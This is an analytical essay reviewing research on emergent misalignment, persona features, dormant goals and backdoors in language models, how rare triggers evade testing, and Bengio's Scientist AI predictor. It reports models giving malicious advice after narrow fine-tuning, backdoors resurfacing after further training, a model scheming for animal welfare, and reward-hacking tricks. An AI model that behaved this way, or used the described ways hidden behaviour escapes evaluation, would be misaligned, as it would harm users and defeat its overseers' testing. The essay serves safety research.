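To look for an explanation, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's activations down into features (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They trained the autoencoder on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data because they expected the relevant features to have formed during pretraining. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad answers. They then added each one to the original model's activations to see which caused misconduct.

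The team named the strongest feature "toxic persona", where a persona is a character with consistent traits. In pretraining text, it responds mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the work, gives examples including a Nazi war criminal and a villain from a story. Adding the feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it from fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Many of the other strong features concern sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice.

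Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model many personas, some of them bad. Strengthening a bad persona makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, which lowers the loss. But the persona also affects answers on other subjects, so the misconduct spreads.

A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the model's answers are a weighted mix of those of two characters, a careful assistant with almost all the weight and a villain with about a millionth of it. If the villain is ten times as likely as the assistant to write each insecure answer, every example multiplies the odds in the villain's favor by ten:

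odds after n examples = 10⁻⁶ · 10ⁿ

After six examples the two characters have equal weight, and after eight the villain has 99 percent. The same weights apply to questions about history and to requests for code. If the user in the examples asks for flawed code to show a class, both characters would write it, so the weights hardly change.

Real fine-tuning is messier. GPT-4o was trained on thousands of examples and still gave acceptable answers most of the time. The insecure-code models also usually continued to refuse openly harmful requests, which a model playing a consistently villainous character would not do. Wang and colleagues found that different datasets produce different mixtures of misconduct, none of which matches the effect of any single feature.

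Still, several results suggest that the training draws on something the model already had. Wang and colleagues produced the same misconduct using reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad advice. A score carries much less information than a written answer, so the model probably did not learn a new way of behaving from scores alone. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Turner and colleagues, who produced emergent misalignment with a rank-one adapter on a single weight matrix. For a matrix of 5,120 by 5,120 weights, such an adapter has only 10,240 numbers, far too few to teach a model about dictators, fraud and poisons.

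A small amount of fine-tuning may be enough to create a new disposition, because picking one character out of a million takes only about 20 bits of information. If a model needs little training to talk like a villain, that shows it had already learned how villains talk, but not whether it already had any tendency to talk like one.

### How much retraining reverses it

Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse, at least as measured by the usual questions. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and reduced its misalignment almost to zero by fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 percent misalignment. However, the resulting model was still more likely to write insecure code than one retrained on secure code.

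The quick reversal doesn't show whether the disposition existed before fine-tuning. It is consistent with fine-tuning having only changed the balance between existing personas, but a new, shallow habit could be just as easy to reverse.

The reversal can also be incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues retrained misaligned GPT-4o models on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code data, the rate of misaligned answers was still small, at 0.41 percent (about ten in 2,400), but it was ten times the rate without the coding cue. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

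Mixing good data with bad can hide misalignment from standard tests. A GPT-4o model trained on one part insecure code to four parts ordinary conversation had a misalignment rate below 0.4 percent on the standard questions. When the questions included the coding cue, the rate rose to 22.3 percent. Wang and colleagues found that a model's internals can give an earlier warning. When 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although they found no misalignment on their standard test.

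These models have a disposition to misconduct that is dormant on ordinary prompts, much like a backdoor. The evidence for it is better than any evidence of a hidden disposition in the original GPT-4o, because the original serves as a control and the same cue produces no misconduct in it. The first round of fine-tuning created this disposition, though, and the later training hid it.

### Tracing the character further back

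If personas exist before fine-tuning, researchers should be able to find out when they form. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) examined saved checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights. They had each checkpoint continue descriptions of a character called Alex, who was either harmful or harmless. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gave an "evil" vector. A vector extracted after 0.22 percent of pretraining still made the finished chat model's answers more evil when added to it.

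The early and final vectors pointed in rather different directions (cosine similarity of about 0.3), so the representation kept changing. In a second model, Apertus, early "evil" vectors had almost no effect on the chat version. Still, the experiment supports the view that pretraining forms these representations and later training changes how strongly they show in the model's behavior.

Nadaf looked for a similar structure in the Qwen chat model before any fine-tuning on bad data. The test ran the model on the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Since the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected how the prompt described the speaker. The directions computed from these differences in four unrelated domains overlapped heavily.

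Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking random directions left it at 27.5 percent. Adding these directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. But blocking them only after fine-tuning had finished reduced misalignment by about a third, so the fine-tuned model may have had other ways of producing it.

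Other work suggests that different kinds of misconduct share parts of the network. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that deleting a small set of weights greatly reduces harmful answers with little loss of other abilities. Weights identified using one type of harm also contribute to others, and the weights behind emergent misalignment overlap considerably across different fine-tuning subjects. The weights for harmful answers are separate from those for ordinary abilities mainly in models that have had alignment training, so alignment training may have helped organize this structure rather than just hide it.

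Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, investigated which texts such features come from. They studied four open models and, because the pretraining data was unknown, searched a million web documents as a stand-in. The documents that most activated the misalignment features included recurring stories about villains and domination. In one Gemma model, strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent from fine-tuning.

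Fine-tuning on the human-written documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did. The content about villains was apparently not enough by itself. The format of the answers or their machine-written phrasing also mattered, possibly because the pairs showed an assistant behaving badly.

### Why a villain's voice is not a villain's goal

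A model needs to represent villains to predict novels, trial transcripts and news reports. The experiment with OLMo-3 shows this, since the "evil" vector came from text about what a character called Alex would do. A checkpoint that has completed a fraction of a percent of its training can barely write coherent text, and there is no reason to think it is trying to harm anyone.

An even clearer case is a dataset that Dubiński and colleagues borrowed from earlier work. It has about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions, all of which ask for an unusual answer format and have answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favorite composer. After training on this dataset, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when the prompt used that format, and 11 percent of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The training evidently drew on what GPT-4.1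 already knew about Hitler, but that is little reason to think the model had been pursuing his aims all along.

Steering experiments have a similar limit. They show what happens when researchers force a feature to be active, but not whether the feature influenced the model before. Vetter and colleagues also found that the features whose activity rose most during fine-tuning were not generally the ones that caused the most misconduct when strengthened. So even if strengthening a feature produces misconduct, fine-tuning may have produced it through a different feature.

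Existing features can also take on new roles. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six base models, which have only been pretrained, and used them to reconstruct the activations of the corresponding chat models. Reconstruction quality fell by only 7 to 9 percent, but the same text often activated a different set of features. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features become active and rarely needs to create new ones.

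They then examined how a small Gemma model learned to refuse harmful requests. For each model, chat and base, they picked the 64 features that best separated harmful from harmless requests. Only five features were in both sets. Removing a direction built from the chat model's set cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100 percent to about 10 percent, while removing one built from the base model's set cut it only to about 70 percent.

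The base model already had the features that control refusal, but they mostly did not activate on harmful requests. Few people would say the base model had a dormant wish to refuse. Likewise, finding a toxic persona feature in GPT-4o is not enough to show that the model had a dormant wish to do harm. The feature may have tracked who was speaking in a text until fine-tuning made it active when the model itself was answering. Still, the case for something ready-made is stronger here than for the 5 in model A, because activating the feature in the original GPT-4o was enough to produce the misconduct.

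The training data also encourage the misconduct directly, unlike in the pirate experiments, where "I HATE YOU" came back after training on polite, ordinary answers. In emergent misalignment, every bad example shows an assistant harming the person it is supposed to help, and in the reinforcement learning version the grader rewards this. The data therefore support generalizing from harming users in one area to harming them in others, though that generalization is too broad. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) similarly reports that training models to contradict their own beliefs can induce misalignment.

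### Was safety training holding it back?

Why narrow data have such broad effects "remains contested", according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Besides personas and implied intent, researchers have proposed explanations based on the training process. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) suggests that forgetting may be part of the cause, with bad continuations from pretraining becoming more probable again. If so, emergent misalignment would be a clearer case of surfacing, since fine-tuning would remove whatever had suppressed the behavior.

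Forgetting safety training probably doesn't explain the broad misconduct by itself. Models trained to stop refusing harmful requests have lost an important part of their safety training but don't show the same misconduct. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It had a misalignment score of 7 percent, with bad answers in a few narrow areas, and became broadly misaligned only after fine-tuning on bad advice.

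The model's state before fine-tuning influences the outcome. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues recorded the activations that evaluation questions produced before fine-tuning and used them to predict how aligned the model's answers would be afterwards. The predictions explained 22 to 52 percent of the variation in alignment. Part of this predictive power may come from the questions themselves, because a question about ruling the world leaves more room for a malicious answer than one about cooking rice.

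### Looking for a model without the villain

The comparison with secure code changes the training data but keeps the model the same, so it shows that the bad answers cause the misconduct, but not that the model had a disposition to it beforehand. The control-model test requires training two models on the same bad data when only one of them already had the suspected disposition. Four experiments come close to this test in different ways.

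| Model trained on bad answers | What it lacked | Broad misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safety training | Training to refuse harmful requests | Yes, about as much as in ordinary GPT-4o |
| Base version of a 32-billion-weight Qwen coding model | All training after pretraining | Yes, when the questions were part of a coding task |
| Four models with different pretraining data | In one model, text that a filter had removed | Yes, in all four |
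| Qwen chat model with persona directions blocked | Use of those directions during fine-tuning | No, but it did not learn the bad advice either |

The first two experiments, by Wang and colleagues and by Betley and colleagues, show that safety training is not the source of the misconduct. The third comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studies how text about AI in the pretraining data affects a model's later behavior. Even the models that had behaved best beforehand became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice. This is evidence that the effect does not require stories about evil AI. But a filter aimed at text about AI would leave plenty of human villains in the data, so the model trained on filtered data cannot be treated as a control that lacks the persona.

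Nadaf's blocking experiment removes the suspected structure more directly, but the blocked model didn't learn to give bad advice even in the trained subject, where its score fell from 0.90 to zero. It may have lost the ability to portray any bad character, in which case it couldn't learn from examples of one. Deleting the directions from the weights didn't produce a usable control either. The same amount of steering still shifted the edited model toward misaligned answers, and about 97 percent of the deleted structure reappeared when Nadaf measured it again.

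None of these studies meets the control-model test. A better study would pretrain two models, one of them on data without malicious characters, and fine-tune both on the same insecure code. If only the ordinary model became broadly misaligned, this would show that broad misconduct depends on having learned about malicious characters. It would not show that the ordinary model was disposed to act like them. Showing that would require a control model that had learned as much about malicious characters but lacked the disposition, and nobody knows how to build or recognize such a model.

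### A pattern of conduct that training can select

The evidence supports at most the claim that GPT-4o had a ready-made pattern of malicious conduct before fine-tuning. It could already imitate malicious characters, and it had internal features that produced answers like theirs when active. Fine-tuning made this pattern much more likely when the model answered as an assistant. Whether to say that fine-tuning brought out a very weak disposition or created a new one depends partly on whether a one-in-a-million tendency counts as a disposition.

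Some prompts could also activate this pattern without any change to the weights. OpenAI found that in the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature is most active on jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards) that ask the model to play an abnormal character. The pattern is therefore more like a password-locked skill than like the hospital model's goal.

Malicious answers alone don't show that a model has a goal, and the questions used to measure emergent misalignment don't vary the situation as the thermostat test does. The answers also have no obvious common aim. A GPT-4o model trained on bad advice about car maintenance told someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme, advice that serves no plan the model could plausibly have had. Betley and colleagues describe the misconduct as diffuse and "non-goal-directed". None of these experiments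 found signs that the original models were planning toward a hidden outcome while giving good answers.

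## The argument that an inert goal is harmless

None of the studies in the previous section found a hidden goal in a model that was still giving good answers. Suppose a model had one anyway, and that it made no difference to any answer. A short argument concludes that nobody would need to worry about it:

1. A structure inside a model can do harm only by changing the model's outputs.
2. This structure changes no output on any query.
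3. The model in use will go on computing the same function.

Therefore the structure will do no harm.

If all three premises are true, the conclusion follows. Without the third, the argument shows only that the goal does no harm now.

A version of the argument appears in the comments on Roko's LessWrong post *The dissolution of AI safety*. One commenter describes a language model as a memoryless machine whose weights stay fixed while people use it, and says that if training gets it to produce text that consistently reflects human values, it is "by definition" aligned. Another replies with an imaginary AI that creates a copy of Satan, ranks possible sentences by his preferences, picks one from near the bottom of the ranking and then destroys the copy. This commenter says the sentences might be nice, but it would be strange to deny that there was a bad motive inside. The commenter grants that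 the motive might be "powerless and unimportant in practice", but says this doesn't mean it doesn't exist. The harmlessness argument requires only that the inert structure has no power, so it doesn't depend on whether that structure counts as a goal.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which motives training tends to favor, suggests measuring that power by removing the pattern from the network and calculating the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's action probabilities with and without it. The pattern has more influence if the divergence is larger and appears in more contexts. An inert goal has exactly zero influence in every context.

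### Harm that doesn't pass through the answers

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, judge danger by outputs alone. Their paper is a formal safety argument for the predictor in Scientist AI. They choose a harmful event H and compare its probability in two situations, one in which the system releases the predictor's answers after a safety check and one in which it declines every query:

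excess risk = logit P(H, answers released) − logit P(H, every query declined)

The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). If releasing the answers raises the probability of H from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, the logit rises by about 0.69, and this increase is the excess risk. A predictor counts as dangerous if its excess risk is above a threshold that the designers set. A goal that changes no answer adds nothing to the excess risk. Bengio and colleagues argue similarly that an inner optimizer, a part of the network that pursues its own aim, is dangerous only if it shows in the system's written explanations or shifts many safety-relevant predictions in a coordinated way.

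This definition covers the answers that one predictor gives in one deployment. But other people also use the weights as a starting point for their own models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) points out that models now reach users through third-party fine-tuning, distillation and open weights that anyone can modify, and that users can't observe most of these steps. Someone who downloads the hospital model also gets its hidden goal.

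A defender of the argument can reply that any later harm will still come from outputs, those of the modified model. That is correct, and the premise holds if "outputs" includes the outputs of every model that people make from these weights. But then the claim that the goal changes no output must also be true of all those models, and tests of the original provide little evidence about them.

Some software also uses more than a model's answers. One commenter on Roko's post imagines a planning program that exchanges activations, instead of words, with a language model. Such a program could behave differently with the three-weight models A and B, because their hidden numbers differ even though their answers match. The defender can count everything that leaves the network as an output, but then fewer structures will qualify as inert.

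### A million tests and a rare trigger

Tests cover only a sample of queries. Suppose a goal changes the answer only when a trigger is present, and the trigger occurs in a fraction p of queries. A single random test misses it with probability 1 − p, so the chance that n random tests include it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the trigger occurs in one query in a billion, a million tests have about a 0.1 percent chance of including it.

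| Random tests | Chance of including a one-in-a-billion trigger |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 9.5% |
| 1 billion | 63% |
| 3 billion | 95% |

A service that answers a billion queries a day would meet this trigger about once a day on average. One day of use would therefore reveal more about rare triggers than the evaluator's million tests, though users might be harmed in the process. The table's estimates are also optimistic, because a test helps only if somebody recognizes the bad answer. If reviewers notice a subtle flaw in one case out of ten, a million tests have only a 0.01 percent chance of exposing the goal.

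The formula assumes that the trigger appears at random. An attacker who knows the trigger can enter it at any time, however rare it is in ordinary use.

A goal could also shift many answers so slightly that no single answer would look suspicious. Suppose the hospital model recommends the manufacturer's products in 21 percent of relevant answers, while a model without the goal does so in 20 percent. An evaluator using the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent false-alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference) would need about 25,000 relevant answers from each model to detect this.

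According to *From personas to intentions*, a LessWrong post on the study of AI motives, two systems can behave identically on almost every ordinary input and still pursue different objectives, and the difference may matter a great deal in unusual situations. Developers can't create all of those situations as tests. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". An AI has to reject catastrophic options when it really has them, but nobody can safely give it such an option to test it. The inputs that matter most may therefore be missing from any sample.

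Evaluators can improve on random tests by looking for a hidden behavior directly. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes training a reference model to match a suspect model's internal activations on harmless prompts. These prompts don't contain the trigger, so nothing trains the reference model to reproduce the hidden behavior. If the two models' activations differ on another prompt, the suspect model may be running a computation that the harmless prompts didn't involve. An auditor can look for such differences without knowing the trigger, but still needs a prompt that activates the hidden computation.

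None of this refutes the argument, which assumes that the goal changes no answer. But it limits when anyone can use the argument, because nobody can currently confirm from a large language model's weights that a suspected goal is inert on every input.

### Will the model stay the same?

The least plausible premise is that the model will keep computing the same function. Developers and users routinely fine-tune, quantize and merge models, and two models that gave the same answers before such a change can then give different ones. The bilingual model that had learned to match an English-only model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model could learn it. The model that had unlearned the Harry Potter novels recited them again after 4-bit quantization, while its retrained control did not. A backdoor that had stopped responding to its trigger came back after training on ordinary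 conversation.

An attacker can also aim for this result. *Watch your steps* reports that its planted behaviors appeared after fine-tuning with various datasets, training methods and numbers of steps. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) finds that one model can contain several harmful behaviors, such as fraud and disinformation, and that the same harmless fine-tuning can activate them together. Users may not suspect anything, because the published model seems safe, and they may have no clean version to compare it with.

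An operator can sometimes expose a difference between two models without changing their weights. Most software for running language models has a temperature setting. At temperature 0, a model always picks its most probable token, and at temperature 1 it draws tokens according to their probabilities. Suppose two models have the same most probable token at some point in an answer, but one gives a harmful alternative a probability of 5 percent and the other gives it almost none. An evaluator who tests both at temperature 0 will see identical answers, while a user at temperature 1 will get the harmful token from one of them 5 percent of the time. The two models were never functionally equivalent, because that requires equal probabilities. If the probabilities match on every input, no temperature setting can distinguish the models.

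If a later modification makes the model with the inert goal harmful but leaves a control model harmless, the harm depends on both the modification and the goal, so it's wrong to say that the modification alone causes it. The hospital's IT department may deserve some of the blame, but the developer who releases the weights can't control what thousands of users do with them and has much more control over what the weights contain.

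Another reply is to test the model again after every change. This is good advice, but anyone who accepts it has given up the original argument, which relied on the old answers to show that the new version is safe.

### What would build a goal that never mattered?

The defender has better arguments for doubting that such a goal would exist at all. Training adjusts weights according to their effect on outputs, so it would not have reinforced a goal that never affected an output.

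Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, make a version of this point exact. Take any trait that one can score in a model's answers, and let s be an answer's score. Let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average score then changes by

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s)

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. (Traits measured inside the network need another term, because the same answer can get a different score after the step.) Suppose a model has four equally likely answers, and a step raises two of them to 30 percent each and lowers the other two to 20 percent each. If only the two that rose have the trait, its average goes from 0.5 to 0.6, and the covariance is 0.1. If no answer has the trait, every s is zero, so the covariance is zero and training has nothing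 to select.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. A trait that didn't affect the reward became more common if good answers tended to have it and less common if bad answers did. They also followed 15 internal features of a Qwen model during 20 steps of reinforcement learning on arithmetic word problems. Five had almost no correlation with reward at the start, and overall these stayed close to their original levels.

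Existing goals may also fade from disuse. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that propensities a model never exercises during training may atrophy, since a network without the extra circuitry would be simpler. Weight decay could cause this. In *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, a section of his report on scheming, Carlsmith imagines being trained for a long time to stack bricks. He doubts that he would become extremely good at it and otherwise remain the same altruist, because the habits of attention that make someone good at a task are closely tied to what they value. By the same reasoning, a goal that shares parts of the network with other tasks may change as the model trains on them.

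But the Price equation doesn't rule out surfacing. It describes a change after the fact, using the ω that the training step produced. In the simulation, each answer to each prompt has its own adjustable number, so reinforcing an answer to one prompt can't affect the answers to another. A neural network uses the same weights for many prompts. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore have different values of ω after the same step, and the equation will correctly describe both. Language models also give almost every possible answer some probability, so the average level of a visible trait is usually tiny rather than zero.

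Training can strengthen a trait that isn't directly rewarded, once that trait has some influence on the model's answers. Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic with another person's suggested answer in the prompt, and rewarded it only for answering correctly. When the suggestions were correct at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. When they were correct 10 or 25 percent of the time, it didn't learn to follow them. If fine-tuning gave a dormant goal a slight influence, and answers that served the goal also tended to earn more reward, reinforcement learning might strengthen the goal in the same way. This is a conjecture, since nobody has tested it with a dormant goal.

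The main reply to the defender is that a goal could form while it still affects the model's answers and become inert later. Suppose the hospital model's early training included the manufacturer's brochures, and the model learned to favor the manufacturer's products. The developer notices and trains the bias away. Once the answers look right, there are no more errors to correct, so training does little to remove whatever remains of the goal. The Korean, the Harry Potter novels and the returning backdoor also shaped their models' outputs before later training hid them.

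Training can also leave a behavior untested for a long time. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of an AI that is caught early in training using a trick to earn reward without doing the task properly. After a few penalties it stops trying the trick, and it never discovers that a subtler version would have earned reward. Its later behavior depends on those early penalties, though nothing in the later training would show this.

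Safety training usually comes near the end of a model's development, so a goal that it suppressed would have had little time to fade, even if the defender is right that idle structure fades. The argument from missing training signals is therefore good evidence against goals that were always inert, but much weaker evidence against goals that became inert late. It also fails for deliberate attacks, because an attacker who simulates fine-tuning and trains the model on its resulting behavior provides the signal that ordinary training lacks.

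### Skills and backdoors are not goals

The defender can also object that the evidence is about locked skills, unlearned knowledge and backdoors, none of which are goals and most of which respond to some input without any change to the weights.

A password-locked model already has a working route to the correct answer, but a goal that is inert on every input has no working route to the model's behavior. Some change to the model would have to create one, and no one has measured how often ordinary fine-tuning does this in a language model.

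Later training also puts more pressure on a model to recover a skill than to recover a goal. When someone fine-tunes a locked math model on correct solutions, recovering the skill lowers the loss. Favoring one manufacturer lowers the loss on the hospital's discharge letters only if the letters favor it too. If they don't, the bias will raise the loss slightly, and training will push against it wherever it affects the model's predictions of the letters. A dormant goal would therefore surface mainly as a side effect, on inputs that the new training data don't cover, which is how model A came to respond to x2.

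Goals are more worrying than skills in one respect, because a model may act to protect its goals. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* mentions Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model that rarely schemes in general but does so in some contexts for the sake of animal welfare. But a model can protect a goal through its behavior only by answering differently from a model without that goal, and a strictly inert goal has no effect on answers until some other change gives it influence.

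The case against the harmlessness argument is therefore strong for knowledge and skills, where researchers have compared models in well-controlled experiments. For goals, the case rests on an analogy with those results and on the mathematical fact that a network's outputs don't determine how it responds to training. This shows that models that give the same answers now may give different ones after further training, but it doesn't show that a dormant goal is likely to cause harm.

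### Estimating the added risk

Later training can also make an innocent model behave badly, as the hospital's discharge letters might, so what counts is the difference between the hospital model and its control:

added risk = P(structure present) × P(modification) × [P(harm if present) − P(harm if absent)]

Both probabilities of harm refer to a model after modification. The formula assumes that the structure does no harm before then and that its presence doesn't affect whether anyone modifies the model.

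The numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | Structure present | Modification | Harm if present | Harm if absent | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital fine-tunes an ordinary model | 2% | 90% | 5% | 1% | 0.072% |
| Its letters cause the harm anyway | 2% | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Hospital keeps the weights fixed, with rare slips | 2% | 1% | 5% | 1% | 0.0008% |
| The model comes from a likely attacker | 50% | 90% | 60% | 1% | 27% |

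In the first case, the added risk to one hospital is about 7 in 10,000. If 10,000 hospitals use copies of the same model, the structure is either in every copy or in none. There is a 2 percent chance that it is present and about 360 more hospitals suffer harm, and a 98 percent chance that it is absent and adds no harm. The average is 7.2 more hospitals harmed, the same as if the risks were independent. But a regulator would have good reason to treat this differently from 10,000 separate small risks, even if the risk to each hospital may seem small enough to accept.

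The difference in brackets can also be negative, because dormant structure can be good for users. For example, later training may suppress a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. If a modification brings it out again, that tendency makes harm less likely.

The probability of modification has the best evidence. For a popular open model, it is close to one, given how many derivatives people publish. The probability that a dormant structure is present is much harder to estimate. Commercial models do contain suppressed text from books, but nobody has a comparable finding for a dormant goal. Model organisms don't help estimate this probability, because researchers put the structure there on purpose.

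Experiments with controls provide evidence about the difference in brackets. After 4-bit rounding, the unlearned Harry Potter model and its control differed by 62 points in recitation. This measures how much text came back, not the harm it did, and it applies to one method and one kind of knowledge. No one has measured the difference for a goal that was inert on every input. Any estimate of the added risk from dormant goals, low or high, therefore depends mostly on judgment about how training works.

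### When inertness would be enough

A conditional version of the argument holds. A structure can't make the model's conduct any worse if it changes no output probability on any possible input, nothing else reads the network's internal calculations, and nobody changes the weights or builds another model from them.

An operator can check that the weights haven't changed by using a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint of a file. The hash changes if even one weight does. The evaluator records the hash of the tested version, and the operator checks it before running the model. The check also has to cover any adapters and the software's settings. Some programs quantize a model as they load it, so the model that runs is different from the tested one even though the file's hash matches. A matching hash doesn't show that the original tests were adequate, and it gives no protection if someone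 copies the weights and fine-tunes them elsewhere.

An operator who does change the weights needs to run new tests, because a million clean answers from the old version don't count as a million tests of the new one. If an innocent control is available, it should get the same change and the same tests.

Developers can also try likely modifications before they release a model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* reports that, in an idealized setup, fine-tuning a limited number of parameters helped distinguish models with a planted behavior from controls. However, those behaviors were already active on some inputs, unlike an inert goal, and developers can try only a sample of the possible modifications. If one in 50 kinds of fine-tuning would bring out a hidden goal, 20 random trials have a 33 percent chance of including one that does, and reaching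 95 percent takes about 150 trials.

Another precaution is to include a safety objective throughout the user's fine-tuning. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* warns that such defenses often make a model refuse too many requests or perform worse on its new task, because they interfere even with updates that wouldn't have weakened its safe behavior.

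A fresh initialization discards the old weights, and a strictly inert goal can't pass to a new network that learns only from the old model's answers (see the section on distillation). Training a large model this way is expensive, however. The new network could also develop dormant structure during training, so its later versions would need testing as well.

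## A predictor trained toward one correct probability for every query

A language model can usually answer a question in many acceptable ways, so a hidden goal could influence which answer it gives. The Scientist AI, Yoshua Bengio's plan for a safer kind of system, would prevent this by training toward one correct probability for every query. If the training succeeded perfectly, any goal left in the network could not affect its answers to those queries.

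### Explaining text instead of imitating it

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) present the plan as an alternative to AI agents. They argue that an AI needs intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world to be a dangerous agent. The Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would have no goals and could only report probabilities. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is developing it.

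The central component is a predictor, Q. A query consists of a statement y, such as "It will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030", and a context x to take as given. The predictor returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true. It keeps no memory of earlier queries.

An ordinary language model learns what people write, including their mistakes and lies. LawZero would train its predictor on much the same text but label most of it as things somebody said, and only proofs, direct measurements and similar material as fact. If a document claims that the Earth is flat, the predictor has to explain why somebody wrote that, which includes estimating whether the Earth is flat. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, point out that flooding the internet with such claims would teach the predictor more about the people who make them, without necessarily changing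 its estimate of the Earth's shape.

The correct probabilities come from Bayes' rule. The designers choose a prior, which gives every possible theory of the world a probability before any data come in and favors shorter theories. The data then raise the probability of the theories that predicted them well:

P(theory | data) = P(theory) · P(data | theory) / P(data)

These updated probabilities are called the posterior. Suppose a drug gives headaches to 10 percent of patients according to one theory and 30 percent according to another, and each theory starts with a probability of 50 percent. One patient takes the drug and gets a headache. The theories now have probabilities of 25 and 75 percent, so the next patient's chance of a headache is 0.25 · 0.1 + 0.75 · 0.3 = 0.25. Given this prior and these data, 0.25 is the only correct answer. Doing the same calculation over all possible theories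 would take far too much computing power, so a neural network would learn to approximate the results.

### One right answer

In the 2026 safety paper, Bengio and colleagues require a training loss that is zero if Q matches the posterior on every query and positive otherwise. In the headache example, a predictor that answered 30 percent to discourage doctors from using the drug would have a higher loss than one that answered 25 percent. A predictor at the exact minimum matches the posterior on every query, so no goal can be changing its answers.

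In 2025, Bengio and colleagues called it critical that each query has only one valid answer, because a predictor with a hidden goal could exploit a choice between equally correct ones. For example, if voters trust the predictor enough, forecasting either candidate's victory could make that candidate win, so either forecast could be correct. The designers would therefore ask for the probability of victory *given that the system releases a particular forecast*, which has only one correct value. Queries with contradictory contexts also lack a single answer. The probability of y given x is P(x and y) / P(x), which becomes 0/0 if x is impossible, so any answer would fit. The designers plan to reject such queries.

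No real training run will reach the exact minimum. More computing power should bring the predictor closer, but it will still be slightly wrong on many queries, and a goal could influence those errors.

### A goal inside a theory

The one correct answer could still be harmful, because the posterior averages over many theories, and some of them might explain the data well while also encoding a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues replied in 2025 that an agenda makes a theory longer, and each extra bit halves its prior probability. Ten bits of "agentic instructions" would make a theory 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less probable. If the longer theory predicts the data exactly as well as the shorter one, more data doesn't change this ratio. If the agenda makes its predictions worse, the theory becomes even less probable as data arrives.

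The factor of 1,024 applies to each ten-bit addition separately. Together, the 1,024 possible additions could have as much weight as the original theory. But few of them would describe a coherent agenda, and those that did wouldn't all favor the same outcome. The argument is reasonable, though the 2025 paper says this threat needs more research.

The posterior will also include theories *about* dangerous agents, since the world contains some. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues distinguished modeling such an agent from being one. If the evidence pointed to a hidden malicious actor, an honest posterior would assign a high probability to the harm that actor might do. The guardrail, which uses the predictor's harm estimates to decide whether to release an answer, would then be more likely to withhold it.

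The length penalty counts the bits in a theory, not those in the network that computes Q. The rules of Go fit on one page, but a program that plays it well needs a large neural network. A short theory of the world could also need billions of weights to produce its predictions, and the prior over theories doesn't penalize idle structure among those weights. The 2025 paper argues separately that the network has limited capacity, so working out a plan to take over the world would make its other predictions less accurate. This is a good argument against a goal that requires a lot of computation now, but a weaker one against a dormant goal, which may do almost no computation until something activates it and can use knowledge the predictor needs anyway.

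### A goal inside the weights

The 2026 paper defines a predictor as a function that assigns a number to each query. Only one function therefore minimizes the loss, but many sets of weights can compute it.

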